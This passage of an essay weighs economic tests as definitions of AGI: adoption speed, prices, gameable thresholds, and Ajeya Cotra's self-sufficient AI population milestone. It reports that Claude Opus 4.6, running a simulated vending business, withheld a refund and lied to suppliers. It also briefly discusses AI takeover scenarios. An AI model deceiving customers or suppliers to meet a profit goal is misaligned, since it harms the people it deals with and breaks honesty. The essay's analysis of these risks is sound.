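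The comparison supports both sides, because the immigrant surgeon may wait years for a licence. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* lists other obstacles that intelligence alone doesn't remove, including limited energy and employees who hate AI. It adds that human colleagues may come to limit what the AI can achieve. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects may be gradual at first but later depart from the pattern of earlier technologies.

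The reply seems right about part of the delay. Today's AI needs training, new software and instructions largely because it can't work things out for itself, and a more general system would need less of all three. It would still need a licence, electricity and someone's permission. This suggests looking for AGI first in work where permission is easy to get. If remote freelancers, who need no licence, kept most of their customers for years after a cheap AI went on sale, the most likely explanation would be that the AI couldn't do their work. It would be much harder to tell why hospitals kept their doctors, because licensing rules could also explain it.

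### Confirmation after the decision

Slow adoption creates a practical problem even for someone who uses economic outcomes only as evidence of AGI. Suppose 1% of firms use an AI system in its first year on sale, and the ratio of users to non-users then grows by half every year. Half of all firms will use the system after a little over 11 years, or after between six and seven if the ratio doubles every year. A government that waited for a visible effect on output would learn that the system was AGI long after deciding whether to allow its release, whether to restrict exports of the chips that run it, and what to teach in schools.

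AI Snake Oil calls definitions based on impact impractical because they don't help anyone anticipate where diffusion will lead. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect. They don't think this matters much, because a company's announcement of AGI would not give governments or businesses a reason to do anything differently.

Supporters of economic tests can answer that some economic evidence arrives early, since trials on paid work come before general use, and share prices and interest rates respond to expectations. But trials are evidence of ability, and investors also have to judge that ability, with no special way of observing it.

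Some decisions can wait for economic evidence. Spending on unemployment benefits already rises when people lose their jobs, without anyone having to predict when that will happen. A legislature could likewise pass a law now that would pay every adult if the labour share fell below a certain level, without needing a forecast or a definition of AGI. The lateness of an economic test is a serious objection when the decision is hard to reverse, such as whether to release a dangerous system, but a minor one when the decision is how to share money that AI has already generated.

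### Prices and difficulty

Economic tests usually measure work by its price, which reflects how scarce the work is relative to demand. In 1900, a clerk who could add long columns of figures quickly and accurately had a valuable skill. Calculators later made the service almost free. Mental addition remained just as hard, but the price no longer reflected that difficulty.

When machines take over some of the work in an economy, pay shifts to whatever is still scarce, as it did when farm workers found other jobs. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, one speaker points out that machines took over the paid jobs of the early 19th century, yet the share of people of prime working age with jobs is now the highest on record except for the peak in 2000.

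Prices also leave out unpaid work. If two neighbours each look after their own children, that work adds nothing to GDP. If each pays the other $20,000 a year to look after the other's children, GDP rises by $40,000, although the amount of childcare is the same. A test based on pay would count an AI's ability to do this work only in the second arrangement. Caring for a small child takes patience, quick judgement and an understanding of someone who can't explain what is wrong, so a measure of general intelligence should include it.

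Statisticians can partly correct this by adding unpaid hours to the total at a paid carer's wage, but that wage still depends on how many carers there are.

The best defence of prices as a measure of intelligence is that pay partly reflects difficulty, because skills that take years to learn tend to be scarce. This is reasonable for people but weaker for machines, since, as Davis observes, humans and AI systems find different things difficult. Surgeons train for a long time partly because people memorise slowly, which is not a problem for software. High pay may therefore indicate work that is hard for people and easy for an AI. An AI that did the best-paid half of all work might show less intelligence than one that could run a nursery.

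### Thresholds worth money

People who gain or lose money when a number passes a threshold will try to change the number or the threshold. In France, extra labour rules apply to firms with at least 50 employees, and unusually many firms stop at 49. The AGI clause in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft gave both companies a similar reason to argue about the threshold for AGI.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that those with the most at stake were still making the decision, even with the expert panel of 2025. It also reported that Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and planned to "define what that means" at that point. This would let the company set the standard after seeing the result, making failure unlikely.

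The AI could also game the test. Morris and colleagues note that Mustafa Suleyman's $1 million test may encourage unsafe behaviour because it rewards only profit. Claude Opus 4.6 showed this kind of behaviour when it ran a simulated vending-machine business, withholding a customer's refund and lying to suppliers.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because it applies to any test with money attached. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a benchmark, and according to jasmi.news, declaring AGI might help a start-up raise funds whatever the definition. It would also attract scrutiny and perhaps a backlash. How easily a test can be manipulated depends more on the size of what it measures than on whether it is economic. A company can shift profits between subsidiaries or persuade one investor to pay too much for its shares, but it can't make the world economy grow by 10%.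 Unfortunately, the economic tests that are hardest to manipulate are also the last to produce a result.

Legislators can't avoid the problem by leaving terms vague. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* stresses that definitions affect whether legal rules work and whether anyone can enforce them. A safer law would use several measures, have an independent body collect them, and scale its consequences gradually so that nobody gains much from being just on one side of a threshold.

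### The case for economic tests

Most people outside AI research care about AGI because they want to know whether they will keep their jobs, whether medicine will improve and who will be rich. Narayanan and Kapoor reject OpenAI's definition as a test, but they say it is potentially very useful to anyone who cares about impact, since an AI that outperformed people at most valuable work would unquestionably have an impact. A high score on tests of faculties such as memory doesn't guarantee one.

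A test of ability may also have no natural boundary to find. *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen, 2026), a talk at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is becoming very powerful but doubts that AGI is a well-defined concept. Cowen sees a continuum rather than a single point. If he is right, the median adult's ability is as arbitrary a threshold as 10% growth, and it is reasonable to draw the line where people's lives change.

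Tests of human intelligence rely on outcomes too. Alfred Binet designed the first widely used one in 1905 to identify French schoolchildren who needed extra help, and psychologists have since checked such tests partly by whether the scores predict success at school and work. If an AI scored 100% on every test of ability, but customers who were free to use it at almost no cost found it useless, it would be sensible to conclude that the tests had missed something. Economic outcomes can be used to correct ability tests, even though they don't define intelligence. They are especially valuable because developers can't prepare for every customer.

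The difference between Norland and Sorland matters to a finance ministry. If both countries get most of their tax revenue from wages, Sorland urgently needs another source and Norland does not. A test that gave the same result for both would be useless to their ministries. An economic outcome depends on how people use the system, which makes it a bad definition of intelligence but a good guide to tax policy.

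Officials responsible for security, by contrast, would need to know what the system can do, because Norland's ban doesn't stop a thief from copying it or a criminal from misusing it. They would make a serious mistake if they took normal growth and full employment as signs that there was nothing to guard against.

This is a strong case for measuring economic outcomes and attaching some policies to them, but a weaker case for calling the outcome AGI. Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" already classifies AI by the size of its effects, and using it avoids suggesting that Norland's system is less intelligent.

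### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, has proposed a milestone that depends on use but not on prices. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she argued at the start of 2026 that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down". Her alternative is a completely self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

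The systems would first have to keep the electricity on and repair the buildings. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips and build new data centres. They would also have to make scientific discoveries to find new sources of energy and materials when the old ones ran out. Any essential task that only people can do would end the process.

Cotra's milestone avoids several problems with economic tests. It doesn't depend on wages or profits, so neither a monopoly nor a shortage of carers can change the result. It doesn't involve customers either, so a preference for human waiters has no effect. An AI company can't meet it with a profitable but narrow product, such as a program that only trades shares, because the milestone requires physical work such as repairing power lines.

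But the twin-country case also applies to Cotra's milestone. Norland's system might be capable of running every factory, but if people still do that work and the robots don't exist, Norland has no self-sufficient AI population. Cotra acknowledges this and contrasts her milestone with a similar definition of AGI by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, which is based only on capabilities. She thinks depending on deployment makes her milestone a better forecasting target. She expects chipmakers and AI companies to race to automate their own work as soon as they can, with regulation or habit delaying them by no more than a couple of years. Someone who expects diffusion to take decades can see from the forecast that they disagree with her.

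Self-sufficiency doesn't define general intelligence either. Bacteria have copied themselves for billions of years without general intelligence, and a large collection of specialised machines might conceivably do the same for a long time. An AI with every mental ability of a well-educated adult would still fail a test of self-sufficiency if it had no robots. *A Definition of AGI* lists "Self-Sustaining AI" as a separate concept that could come before or after AGI.

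Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone because of its connection to human extinction. An AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own power supply would soon shut down. She warns that AI could take over the world while still depending on people for physical work, so governments should not wait for self-sufficiency before acting.

Nobody can run the test directly. Cotra expects a period in which people still do a few jobs and no one is sure whether the machines could manage without them. The closest existing statistic may be capital's share of spending on electronics, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks. In early 2026, Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.
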